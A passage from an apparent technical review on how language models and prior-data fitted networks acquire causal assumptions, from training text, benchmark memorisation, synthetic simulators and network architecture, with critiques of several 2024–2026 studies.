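Another approach is to test a model on text it saw in training and on similar text it didn't. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) did this in *Causal Understanding by LLMs* with more than 18,000 sentences, including paraphrases. Some came from medical abstracts in The Pile, a public collection of training text, and the rest from abstracts published after 2024. Seven models classified each sentence as claiming a direct cause, a hedged or conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Six had trained on The Pile, and the seventh, a version of Qwen, had not.

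Accuracy was almost the same on old and new sentences, with a difference of less than 1.5 percentage points for the models trained on The Pile. The team concluded that the models fail because they lack a structured representation of causes, not because they were trained on too few causal examples.

The overall scores, which ranged from 17.5% to 32.8%, undermine that conclusion. Random guessing would give 25%. In the older set, 598 of the 1,434 original sentences claimed no relationship, so always giving that answer would have scored about 42%, higher than any of the seven models.

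We can't tell from scores this low whether exposure matters. A model that had retained something useful from the older abstracts would score better only if it could also apply the four labels sensibly. If it picks labels more or less at random, it will score about 25% on both sets however much it has retained. Equal scores would be informative if the models did well on both sets, because an advantage from exposure could then have shown up.

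The task was also a poor way to detect whether an abstract had been in a model's training data. The prompt included the sentence to be labelled, and the right label depended on how strongly that sentence was worded. The abstracts in the training data would not have carried the labels "direct causal" or "correlational", so even a perfect memory of an abstract would have helped little.

Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models never learned the causal patterns or learned them but couldn't apply them. They note that reliable memorisation seems to take more than 100 repetitions. They also tested memory directly by asking the models to choose between original sentences and paraphrases. The models trained on The Pile chose the original 24.8% of the time, again close to chance. For several models, the spread of probabilities differed between old and new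 sentences, but Qwen was one of them, so exposure to The Pile is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Word order mistaken for causation

A model can also pick up a causal claim that its training text never made. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) invented 100 numbered events and connected them in a hidden causal graph. They trained Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on text that described which event came before which but never mentioned causes. They then tested whether the model favoured "X causes Y", "Y causes X" or no causal relation.

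In one version of the training text, the earlier event always came first in the sentence, as in "event3 preceded event8". In another, it always came second, as in "event8 followed event3". The two wordings mean the same thing but had opposite effects. The table shows how often the model concluded that the earlier event, X, caused the later one, Y.

| Wording in training | Tested with "X causes Y" | Tested with "Y is caused by X" |
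|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model had learned which event number tends to come after which, and it treated that order as causation. The scoring may have exaggerated the effect, because Joshi and colleagues compared the options by the probability of their last word. That word was always an event number, so a tendency to complete "event3" with "event8" was enough to produce these figures. Versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion weights had the same tendency. Reversing the events in just 10% of the sentences weakened it considerably.

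When the order of mention was randomised, the models made a second error. They now used the actual timing of the events, but tended to conclude that the earlier event had caused the later one. The larger models committed this post hoc fallacy more often. The smallest model correctly concluded from the timing that the later event had not caused the earlier one in 77% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. It did worse with counterfactual statements. When told that Y would not have happened without X, it concluded that X caused Y only 29% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

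Joshi and colleagues infer that language models may not learn much causal knowledge beyond what their training text explicitly states. That conclusion is broad, given that it rests on a 2023 model and events with numbers for names. Their results also complicate the parrot account of Zečević and colleagues, in which correct causal answers repeat causal facts from the training data, because the model produced causal claims from text that contained none. In the exercise example, if most articles happen to mention exercise before sleep, a language model could come to favour model A even if no author had claimed that exercise improves sleep, so counting the causal statements in the corpus would not explain the preference.

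### Has the model seen the benchmark?

When the training text is private, researchers can test whether a model can reproduce a benchmark from memory. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) did this for six graphs from BNLearn, a widely used repository. In one test, they gave models such as GPT-4 only a graph's name and asked for its variables. In another, they gave the name and all the variables and asked for the arrows. They repeated both tests on four graphs from recent scientific papers. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a model lists every correct item and no wrong ones, and 0 if it gets none right.

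| Graph | Variables, from the name alone | Arrows, from the name and variables |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Each of the four recent graphs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first column is the better evidence of memorisation, because a graph's variables can be hard to guess from its name. Nobody would guess from the name Asia, for example, that it is a small graph about the causes of breathlessness. The arrows are easier to work out without having seen the graph, because someone who knows that smoking causes cancer can draw part of the Cancer graph from the variable names. For Child and Alarm, the model listed all the variables but got many of the arrows wrong, so it can remember a graph's variables without remembering all its arrows.

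Srivastava and colleagues then compared how well language models build old and recent graphs. A method that builds a graph through a series of prompts scored 0.93 on Asia. On the recent graphs, it scored 0.60 for the effects of COVID-19 on breathing, about 0.55 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.31 for bus delays in Sweden and 0.05 for complications of COVID-19.

Memorisation probably accounts for some of this gap, but the recent graphs also look harder. The one for COVID-19 complications has 63 variables, compared with 8 in the Asia graph, and the five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially. When the team tried newer models, trained after the recent graphs were published, the scores were similar. The team thinks the graphs were too rare in the training text for the models to memorise them.

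A score of 0.60 is respectable for a graph that the model apparently can't recall. It suggests that the model had learned a good deal about the disease without storing this diagram. When a model can draw much of a graph in one test but gets no arrows right in another, it has presumably responded to the prompt's request for recall. The zeros in the table are therefore evidence about the model's memory of the graph, but only weak evidence of what it could work out.

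*Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) also found that recall varied between benchmarks. Models recalled far more of the variable names in the Sachs benchmark than in the other five, for which they mostly produced unrelated names. The researchers based their main conclusions on those five, but accepted that low recall can't rule out that the models had seen them before.

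In *DMCD*, KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) report tests that found no sign that GPT-5.2 had memorised the benchmarks' causal graphs. DMCD is a system from their company, Causify AI, in which GPT-5.2 drafts a causal graph from descriptions of the variables, and statistical tests on the data then help to revise it. GPT-5.2 could not complete distinctive sentences from the papers that introduced the benchmarks or identify those papers from the variable descriptions.

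For a simulated chemical plant, the team also removed all the descriptions from GPT-5.2's input and left only the labels X1, X2 and so on, which the published graph uses too. The F1 score fell from 0.21 to 0.07. The team took this as evidence against memorisation, because GPT-5.2 should still have been able to reproduce a memorised graph. But many graphs use those labels, so without the descriptions the prompt no longer identified which one to recall.

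In a second, more convincing experiment, the team took a set of environmental measurements, replaced the variable names with neutral labels, reworded the descriptions and removed the dataset's name. This kept the meaning but removed most of the cues that might help a model recall a memorised graph. The score was 0.79, compared with 0.75 before. Scores on the computer-monitoring benchmarks also stayed high, except for one group of datasets where they fell from 0.42 to 0.33 and from 0.61 to 0.49.

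The findings of KaPatel and colleagues don't contradict those of Srivastava and colleagues, because the benchmarks were different and those used to test GPT-5.2 were more obscure. They also do little to undermine the parrot account. A model that has never seen a particular graph may still have read that sunlight warms the air, and it could assemble a new graph from many such facts. Rewording the descriptions tests whether the model memorised a diagram, but not whether the individual arrows came from the training text, as they very likely did for well-known physical relationships.

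### Questions about later events

Researchers can reduce the risk of memorisation by writing questions from material that appeared after a model's training data ended. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* by collecting BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024 and having GPT-3.5 turn them into multiple-choice questions about causes and effects. The resulting benchmark, CausalProbe 2024, has an easy version and a hard version with deliberately misleading options. They compared it with three earlier benchmarks.

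| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (text from before 2011) | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE (text from before 2020) | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet (text written by ChatGPT) | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe 2024, easy | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe 2024, hard | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

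All four models did worst on the new questions. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mainly retrieve causal knowledge from training and can't deduce new causal knowledge as people do.

But the new questions may be harder, since the team did not match the benchmarks for difficulty. The two versions of CausalProbe are equally new and come from the same articles, yet Claude 3 Opus scored 6.6 points lower on the hard one. That gap is well over half the size of its 10.3-point drop from e-CARE to the easy version. CausalNet was also recent, and three of the four models did better on it than on the older e-CARE. Chi and colleagues suggest that CausalNet's text, which ChatGPT wrote, resembles what such models had trained on. This is plausible, but it means that a benchmark's date alone doesn't explain the scores.

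Feng and colleagues cite a similar drop in a 2023 study by Angelika Romanou and co-authors, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal relations between events after January 2022 than on those between earlier events. News events also differ from year to year, so this comparison has some of the same weakness.

A better comparison would use new questions that closely match the old ones in form and difficulty. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes such a comparison for mathematics, in which models scored higher on public benchmarks than on equivalent unpublished ones. The gap was larger for models that were more likely to generate the public questions, which is more direct evidence of memorization than a drop in scores alone.

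*METER* (2026) handles the problem by discarding every question that models could answer without the accompanying passage of text. On the remaining questions, irrelevant details easily distracted the models, and on the more advanced ones their answers often departed from the passage. The filter makes METER a better test of whether models can use a text they are given. But because it removes the questions that models could answer from training knowledge alone, the results can't show how often that knowledge is enough.

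The models tested in CausalProbe date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score much higher. But a higher score would not show where the answers came from, because newer models have trained on later text, which may include the news articles and the benchmark itself.

### Tracing an answer to documents

Training-data attribution starts from a particular answer and estimates which training documents influenced it. The direct method would be to delete one document, train the whole model again and see how the answer changes. Since that is impractical for billions of documents, researchers estimate the result with influence functions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give the standard formula in *Under the Influence*. For a document z and an answer q, it is

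influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, which is high when the network assigns a text low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on the document. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights, and so how tightly the training data as a whole constrain those weights. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H estimates how the weights would shift if the document had counted slightly less in training. Multiplying the result by ∇L(q) converts that shift into a change in the loss on the answer. A large positive number means that without the document the network would have assigned the answer a lower probability.

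In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) applied this approach to two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their training text. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. For simple mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same type. Many of the most influential documents demonstrated a method, using formulae or code.

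If the same holds for causal questions, the documents that influence a model when it recites the claim that exercise improves sleep should be about exercise and sleep, and they should have little effect on its answer to a question about fertiliser and crops. When the model applies a rule, such as reading an effect directly from the results of a randomised trial, the same statistics tutorials should influence its answers about both topics. This is still a prediction, because Ruis and colleagues tested arithmetic and algebra-like tasks rather than causal ones.

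Influence scores can be poor estimates because the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore checked the scores by training small models on text with and without the sentences that supported certain facts or grammatical patterns. They then tested whether influence functions could find the removed sentences.

For facts, retraining without the supporting sentences lowered accuracy surprisingly little, from 18.8% to 15.1% on one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. A few answers improved. For instance, a model retrained without the sentences about Warsaw might stop naming it as the capital of the Czech Republic and correctly choose Prague.

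The team then looked at facts that the model did lose when the sentences were missing. Of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for each fact, at most 35% on average mentioned both things that the fact connects, such as Paris and France. On Wikipedia, with one of the better methods, 66% mentioned only one of them. These sentences are loosely relevant and may have helped the model, but they don't state the fact. Someone who searched the top of such a list for the source of a causal claim about sleep could easily find a sentence that only mentions sleep.

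*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that a single type of attribution method may give an incomplete view of the training data's influence, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the conclusion they want.

### What a correlation between corpus and answer can establish

A model's accuracy can rise with the number of times its corpus states a causal relation even if the model never relies on those statements, because the truth of the relation may contribute to both. Because smoking causes lung cancer, people have written so thousands of times, and the corpus is also full of death rates, laboratory results and medical histories that point to the same conclusion. A model that repeats the statement and a model that works out the answer from the other evidence would show similar correlations between accuracy and the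 number of statements.

Invented relations avoid this problem. Blaonges don't exist, so when OLMo's accuracy rose with the number of inserted statements, those statements must have been responsible. This is good evidence that repeated claims can be enough to give a model a causal assumption, but it doesn't show that the model needs them in other cases. The retraining experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that models don't need them for many ordinary facts, at least when the only sentences deleted are those an automatic filter can find.

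A missing correlation is also weak evidence. The model may be unable to do the task, as with the sentences from The Pile, or it may have learned the relation from paraphrases that the search missed. It may also have learned a general rule from text on other subjects. Its accuracy on exercise and sleep would then depend on how much text about trials it was trained on.

The most useful cases are those where the most frequent claim disagrees with the best evidence. Suppose a thousand articles assert that exercise improves sleep, but one careful trial finds that it makes no difference. A model trained on all of them is following the majority if it answers that exercise improves sleep, but has given more weight to the trial if it answers that it doesn't. Counting claims could not have predicted the second answer. The inserted statements in Feng and colleagues' experiment don't test this, because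 they gave the model no reason to trust one claim over another.

Most of this research also tests models only on whether one thing affects another. A model can answer correctly and still not use that answer when it analyses data. For example, it might output that sleep affects exercise and not the reverse, but answer 80% instead of 50% when given the survey table.

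## Can causal assumptions be built into synthetic training data?

Some networks learn from datasets that a computer program generates, and whoever writes the program chooses which SCMs produce the data and how often each kind occurs. By contrast, nobody controls how often people write online that exercise improves sleep. The networks trained on synthetic data are not trained on any text about exercise or sleep. They take the survey table as input and return an estimate of what would happen if everyone exercised.

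Most models that get their causal assumptions from synthetic training data are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which are transformers trained on large numbers of synthetic datasets to analyse a new dataset given as input. The best known, TabPFN, only makes predictions. Given a table with answers in some rows, it predicts the missing ones without changing its weights. In 2025, several teams extended the idea to causal effects by also simulating interventions.

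### Training on simulated interventions

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, describe a network that repeats the following steps over millions of simulated SCMs:

1. The simulator draws an SCM at random. It picks a causal graph of up to 10 variables and computes each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes, bent by one of three simple functions, plus noise.
2. It runs the SCM undisturbed to produce an observational dataset, which can have as few as 10 rows or as many as 2,200.
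3. It creates some new individuals, notes their characteristics before treatment, sets the treatment to 0 or 1 from outside, and computes the outcome.
4. The network receives the observational dataset, one new individual's characteristics and the chosen treatment, and predicts the outcome.
5. The optimiser adjusts the weights to make the simulated outcome more probable.

The loss for each prediction is

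−log q(y | do(t), x, D),

where D is the observational dataset, x the individual's characteristics, t the treatment, y the simulated outcome and q the probability that the network gave to that outcome. The network never receives the SCM or its graph. It has 7.3 million weights, tiny by the standards of language models, and training takes 48 hours on one graphics card.

The team also trained a control, Dont-PFN, on the same simulated worlds to predict ordinary observational outcomes instead of outcomes after an intervention. Across six kinds of causal graph, Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN. This comparison is close to the one-factor test described in the exercise example. Both networks learned from the same worlds, so Do-PFN's advantage must come from the simulated interventions.

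Proposition 1 of the paper states what the training achieves. Write ψ for the SCM that generated a dataset. Training minimises the average, over everything the simulator produces, of

KL( p(y | x, do(t), ψ) ‖ q(y | do(t), x, D) ).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's prediction is from the true distribution of outcomes under the intervention. The expected loss equals this divergence plus the randomness of the outcome. The network can't affect that randomness, so lowering the expected loss means lowering the divergence.

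The proposition doesn't show that the divergence reaches zero. If two SCMs generate identical observational data but respond differently to an intervention, the network receives the same input and must give the same output for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Robertson and colleagues note that the result does not make every causal effect estimable. The average is also only over the simulator's worlds, so the proposition doesn't cover data from anywhere else. And it describes the target of training, which an actual network only approximates.

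### Where 0.71 comes from

Suppose a simulator generates only worlds that produce the survey table. In 70% of them exercise affects sleep, as in model A, and the other 30% are of type B or C. The network receives the table and has to predict whether a person made to exercise will sleep well. The simulated answer is yes 80% of the time in the type A worlds and 50% of the time in the others, which makes

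0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

overall. As with next-word prediction, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability matches the frequency, so an ideal network answers 0.71.

The same number follows from Bayes' rule, under which a model's probability after seeing data is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of the data under that model. All three models give the survey data the same probability, so the split stays 70:30, and it would even if the survey were ten times as large. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, that observational data do not change the relative probabilities of SCMs that imply the same observational distribution.

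So the simulator's proportions determine the answer. If the designer had made 20% of the worlds type A, the ideal answer would be 0.56, and if all of them were type A, it would be 0.8. Dont-PFN, trained on any of these mixtures, would ideally answer 0.8, because it learns what sleep is like among people who already exercise.

Real simulators also vary the strength of each effect. The answer then depends on the mix of types among the worlds whose data look like the survey, which can differ from the mix among all simulated worlds. Suppose half of all the simulated worlds are type A and half are type C, but a table with 80% agreement turns up in 7% of the type A worlds and only 3% of the type C worlds, because the designer gave hidden causes weaker effects. Then 70% of the matching worlds are type A, and the answer is 0.71 again, even though the designer set a 50:50 split. The strength of the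 correlation is now evidence about its cause, but only because of how the designer chose the effect strengths.

Something like this may explain why Do-PFN had smaller errors than the ordinary regression methods on one set of test datasets, even though a hidden confounder made the effect impossible to identify. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the process behind the data can leave "causal traces" that narrow down the possible effects. That is plausible, but the test datasets used the same three functions and the same range of weights as the training data, so traces that are informative there might not be informative in hospital data.

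The answer 0.71 is wrong in all three models. It is a compromise between 0.8 and 0.5, but for a yes-or-no outcome you can't tell this from the number alone. For continuous outcomes, Do-PFN can represent this uncertainty as a wider spread of predictions, and on the unidentifiable test cases the spread was about as wide as it should have been.

A designer can instead train the network to output the doubt as a separate number. Talupula and Sharma (2026), of the company ProfitOps, do this for factory sensor data in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals*. Their simulator includes worlds labelled "confounded", where the true effect is zero, and the network learns to output the probability that there is no effect. For the exercise survey, the ideal output would be 0.3, the same 30% that the designer chose. Talupula and Sharma call these outputs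 "learned heuristics, not formal guarantees".

### The hope of 2015

Learning causal inference from examples is an older idea than PFNs. Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues treated it as a classification problem in *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference* (2015). Each training example was a whole dataset of two variables, labeled with which one was the cause, and a classifier learned to label new datasets.

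Existing methods for finding the direction of an effect each relied on their own specialised assumptions, which are hard to test in practice. In "Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference", Lopez-Paz and colleagues hoped that a method that learned the telltale patterns from data would "greatly reduce the need of explicitly crafting identifiability conditions a-priori". They didn't claim to remove assumptions altogether. Their mathematics supposes that the training datasets and the new ones come from the same "Mother distribution", and their guarantees hold with respect to it. This is a strong assumption, because it means the new problem has to be the same sort of problem as the old ones.

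Nearly a decade later, Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, tested the hope on CSIvA, a transformer that Nan Rosemary Ke and co-authors had designed to take in a dataset and output a causal graph. The tests used only two variables, X and Y, with one affecting the other and no hidden confounders. Each network trained on 15,000 simulated datasets of 1,500 rows each. Random guessing would get the direction wrong half the time.

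Observational data can show the direction of causation between continuous variables, given some assumptions about the form of the equations. It can't do so for yes-or-no variables, such as exercise and sleep in the earlier example.

The linear non-Gaussian assumption, known as LiNGAM, is that Y = aX + N, where the noise N is independent of X and neither has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Suppose X and N are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y = X + N. The points scatter around the line by the same amount at every value of X. The backward model, which explains X by Y, fails because it also needs independent noise, but the scatter in X depends on Y. When Y is close to 2, both X and N must be close to 1, so X hardly varies, but when Y is close to 1, X could be anything from 0 to 1. If X and N were Gaussian, the points would form an ellipse and both directions would fit equally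 well.

The nonlinear additive noise assumption replaces aX with a curve, giving Y = f(X) + N. The noise is again independent of the cause in the true direction but, with rare exceptions, not in the reverse direction. A post-nonlinear model also transforms the whole sum, for example by cubing it.

When the test datasets came from the same kind of SCM as the training datasets, most of the networks had error rates close to zero, comparable to those of algorithms designed for that kind of SCM. When the test data came from a kind of equation a network had not trained on, it did about as well as random guessing. New noise distributions also often hurt performance, and it was hard to predict when they would.

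Montagna and colleagues then built a continuous counterpart of models A and B. In the first SCM, Y = −X + N, where X and N both follow a skewed distribution called the Gumbel. This SCM satisfies LiNGAM's assumptions, so no linear model from Y to X can produce the same data, but a nonlinear SCM from Y to X can match the joint distribution exactly. Networks trained on only one of the two SCMs got that SCM's causal direction right, while a network trained on equal numbers of both was wrong about half the time.

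In this experiment, the data looked the same under both SCMs, and the choice of training worlds determined which direction the network reported. The result for the even mixture matched the calculation that gave 0.71, with 50:50 in place of 70:30. On linear data with Gaussian noise, which both directions fit equally well, no training mixture did better than guessing.

Such exact ties are rare among continuous models, so mixing is more promising than this example suggests. Montagna and colleagues divided the same 15,000 training datasets among two or three kinds of equation. On linear and nonlinear data, networks trained on these mixtures had an error rate of about 20%, compared with about 50% for networks trained on a single kind of equation other than the one tested. Mixing several noise distributions brought the error rate below 10% for nearly all the noise types tested.

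They conclude that the hope of 2015 "does not appear to be fulfilled", because designers still have to encode the assumptions, now in the training data. This seems right, although a single network can improve on a classical algorithm by covering several kinds of equation, where the algorithm typically requires the user to commit to one. But the designer has to choose which noise distributions to simulate, whereas many classical methods work for any of them. The study covered one architecture, and every simulated dataset had an arrow one way or the other, so either answer the network chose would have been wrong for a table generated by model C.

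### What different simulators leave out

According to Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, existing causal PFNs differ mainly in "what causal structures their priors commit to". Three of them show the range.

Do-PFN's simulator is the least restrictive. It draws many different graphs and doesn't require the effect to be identifiable from the variables given to the network.

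CausalPFN, by Vahid Balazadeh and co-authors, trains on synthetic data in which the treatment depends only on recorded characteristics and chance. This rules out hidden confounders, so comparing people with the same recorded characteristics is enough to estimate the treatment's effect. This method is known as back-door adjustment.

Ma and colleagues' CausalFM has a separate simulator for each of three situations, and the user chooses among them. One is back-door adjustment. The other two allow a hidden confounder but require an extra variable. In the front-door setting, that variable is a recorded intermediate step that carries the whole effect, as physical tiredness might between exercise and sleep. In the instrumental-variable setting, it is something that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment, such as a gym voucher given out by lottery.

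| Network | Simulated worlds | Ideal answer to the exercise survey |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Many graphs, some with hidden confounders | A blend such as 0.71, depending on the proportions |
| CausalPFN | No hidden confounders | 0.8 |
| CausalFM, back-door | No hidden confounders | An effect of 0.6, from 0.8 − 0.2 |
| CausalFM, front-door or instrument | Hidden confounders, plus the required extra variable | None, as the survey lacks that variable |

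Ma and colleagues regard the blend as a defect. They prove that if a simulator gives any weight to worlds that fit the data but have a different effect, and the differences don't cancel out, the network's estimate can't converge on the true effect even with unlimited data. If model A is true, the estimate stays at 0.71 when it should be 0.8. They also show that in a linear model with an instrument, allowing the instrument to share a hidden cause with the outcome makes every effect size compatible with the same data.

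Deleting models B and C from the simulator solves the problem if model A is true. If model C is true, the network converges confidently on 0.8 when the correct answer is 0.5, and the blended answer was at least closer. CausalFM therefore suits users who have good reasons, from outside the data, to rule out the other models. Ma and colleagues say that this step is up to the user. Where there is doubt, they recommend a sensitivity analysis to work out how much a violated assumption could change the result.

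In the CausalFM paper's own tests, CausalFM had an advantage mainly in unusual settings. On front-door problems, its average error was 0.85, compared with 1.27 for Do-PFN. On ordinary back-door problems, the errors were 0.52 for CausalFM, 0.56 for CausalPFN and 0.59 for Do-PFN. These errors varied by about 0.2 from one dataset to another, so the ranking means little.

In September 2026, Jung, Seo and colleagues published a more even-handed comparison, *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*. They simulated each world once, then gave the networks different sets of variables from it. One version of the data included the confounder, another hid it but included an intermediate step, another included an instrument, and another included two noisy stand-ins for the confounder. The people, outcomes and true effects were the same in every version. No causal PFN was best in all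 of them, and the rankings changed considerably between versions.

Jung and colleagues also tested TabPFN, which was not trained on simulated interventions, together with the textbook formula for each situation. TabPFN estimated the ordinary probabilities, and the formula combined them into an effect. This did about as well as the causal PFNs and better than several of them. Here the causal assumption comes from the analyst's choice of formula. Training on simulated interventions is another way to supply it, but has no clear advantage in accuracy, at least on this benchmark.

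### A bias that nobody wrote down

Even when all the confounders are on record, a simulator can tilt the answer. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) describe how in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*. They sampled 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from the training simulators of TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM (for TabPFN they had to add treatments), and measured the confounding in each one as

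Δ = (true average effect) − (raw difference between treated and untreated).

For all three, Δ was heavily concentrated around zero, so in most of the simulated worlds, comparing treated people with untreated people gives nearly the right answer without adjustment.

Synthetic training data can build in a causal assumption that its designer never intended. If the program that generates the data picks the influences on the treatment and on the outcome separately and at random, the two will rarely share a strong influence, which means strong confounders will be rare. A network trained on this data will by default treat the raw difference in outcomes between treated and untreated groups as roughly the effect of the treatment. Melnychuk and colleagues call this prior-induced confounding bias.

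In model C with the job variable W recorded, the raw difference is 0.6 and the true effect is 0, so Δ is −0.6. The paper divides Δ by the standard deviation of the outcome, which gives −1.2. The team's test data, which they describe as strongly confounded, had a Δ of about −0.5. A world like model C would therefore be rare in training.

This differs from the problem behind 0.71 because the data do determine the effect once W is recorded and there are no other confounders. Enough data should then outweigh the presumption, but the bias can shrink more slowly than the network's stated uncertainty, so that a large dataset yields a narrow range around the wrong value. With some very flexible priors, the bias may never disappear. Nobody can calculate its exact size for a given PFN.

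The proposed remedy is a one-step correction, adapted from classical statistics, that does not change the network's weights. It uses π(x), the probability that a person with characteristics x gets the treatment. The correction multiplies the network's prediction error by 1/π(x) for each treated person and by −1/(1−π(x)) for each untreated person, then adds the average of these values to the network's estimated effect. People whose treatment status was unlikely given their characteristics count the most, because they are the ones who reveal confounding.

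In Model C, for example, exercise has no effect, and 88.7% of people with undemanding jobs sleep well, compared with 11.3% of people with demanding jobs. A network might estimate 31.3% instead of 11.3% for exercisers with demanding jobs, and 68.7% instead of 88.7% for non-exercisers with undemanding jobs, because both groups are small and it has little data on them. It would then estimate an effect of 0.2 in each job category. For people with demanding jobs, the correction is the share who exercise (11.3%) times their average error (−0.2) times the weight (1/0.113), which equals −0.2. The correction for people with undemanding jobs is also −0.2. Adding it to the estimate of 0.2 gives the correct effect of 0.

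Applying the correction to a PFN takes an extra step, because the method needs many plausible versions of the network's whole prediction curve and a PFN only gives predictions point by point. The method generates these versions by repeatedly adding simulated rows to the data and updating the predictions. The correction generally improved estimates based on TabPFN, but its benefit for CausalPFN was less clear. On 77 partly simulated datasets, one version of CausalPFN matched the classical benchmark best without the correction in 54% of runs. With more than about 5,000 training rows, TabPFN's poor estimates of π(x) for people who were almost certain to get, or not to get, the treatment also began to worsen the results.

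The correction can't adjust for a confounder that isn't in the data. Without W, everyone in the survey has the same π of 0.5, and the network's predictions of 80% and 20% match the table exactly, so there are no errors to correct. The estimate stays at 0.6, which is right under model A but wrong under models B and C.

### Simulating both outcomes for the same person

A simulator can also simulate the same person, with the same noise, both with and without the treatment, which no experiment can do. Danisman and colleagues use this to train causal PFNs on both outcomes at once. Earlier causal PFNs either learned from one outcome per person and treated the two as unrelated, or learned only the difference between them. Joint training improved the estimates and the stated uncertainty for both individual and average effects on most of the simulated, partly simulated and real benchmarks tested.

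This adds another causal assumption, about counterfactuals, to the training data. The two versions of model A described earlier differ in this assumption, and treating the two outcomes as unrelated gives a third set of numbers.

| Share of people for whom exercise | improves sleep | makes no difference | worsens sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original version | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Model A, alternative version | 60% | 40% | 0% |
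| Outcomes treated as unrelated | 64% | 32% | 4% |

The average effect is 0.6 in every row. Even a perfect trial couldn't show whether exercise ruins the sleep of one person in five or of nobody, and an ideal jointly trained network would output whatever mixture its simulator contained. Danisman and colleagues reasonably argue that assuming no relation between the two outcomes is implausible, since both belong to the same person. But the better benchmark scores can't establish which relation holds in real people, because both outcomes are recorded only for simulated people.

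### What reading the simulator can settle

A simulator is the easiest to inspect of the places where a network could get a causal assumption. Its code shows whether hidden variables exist and what the treatment depends on. Anyone can also run it and count how often a pattern occurs in the samples. Sometimes this is necessary, because the weak confounding that Melnychuk and colleagues found was a by-product of other choices and appeared only in the samples. A researcher can also edit the simulator and retrain the network, which takes a couple of days for one the size of Do-PFN. None of this is possible with a collection of web pages, because no program behind it records why the writers credited exercise and not sleep.

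The code can't establish that the people in the survey resemble the people in the simulator. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Do-PFN's ability to generalise "critically depends" on how well its simulated worlds capture real causal complexity. Their tests on real data, about online sales and law school grades, don't settle whether it generalises, because they had no true interventional outcomes to compare against. They instead generated outcomes by fitting a model to the data under a widely accepted causal graph, so the tests show agreement with that graph.

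Jung and colleagues used a cleverer check on three real randomised trials. They had the networks estimate the effect of a treatment on something measured before the treatment began, such as the immune cell counts of HIV patients at the start of a drug trial. The true effect must be zero. No method did best on all three trials. The check can catch a network that reports nonexistent effects, but in a randomised trial the raw difference between groups is also near zero, so a network that treats correlation as causation could pass.

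To get evidence for the 70:30 split, a designer could collect surveys that later trials had followed up. If the raw comparison had matched the trial result in 70% of cases and the trials had found no effect in the rest, 0.71 would be a sensible prediction for the next survey of the same kind. The split would then depend on those trials and on the assumption that exercise and sleep are a typical case.

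## Can a network's architecture carry causal assumptions?

A designer can also build a causal assumption into a network by choosing its connections before training. Two networks built on different assumptions can therefore fit the same survey table perfectly and still give different answers.

A network that can represent the right SCM won't necessarily learn it, as Xia and colleagues illustrate with diet and blood pressure. They write down four small networks that reproduce the same observational table exactly but give different estimates of how many people would have high blood pressure if everyone ate a high-vegetable diet. The estimates are 21%, 38%, 52% and 65%, while the true figure in the example is 47%. Depending on the network, a doctor would conclude that the diet helps, does nothing or does harm. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that more observational data would not help.

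### Wiring a graph into a network

Xia and colleagues' solution is the neural causal model (NCM), an SCM whose equations are neural networks. Each variable has its own sub-network, which computes the variable from its direct causes and random noise. The designer chooses a causal graph and follows two rules:

1. The sub-network for Y receives X as an input only if the graph has an arrow from X to Y.
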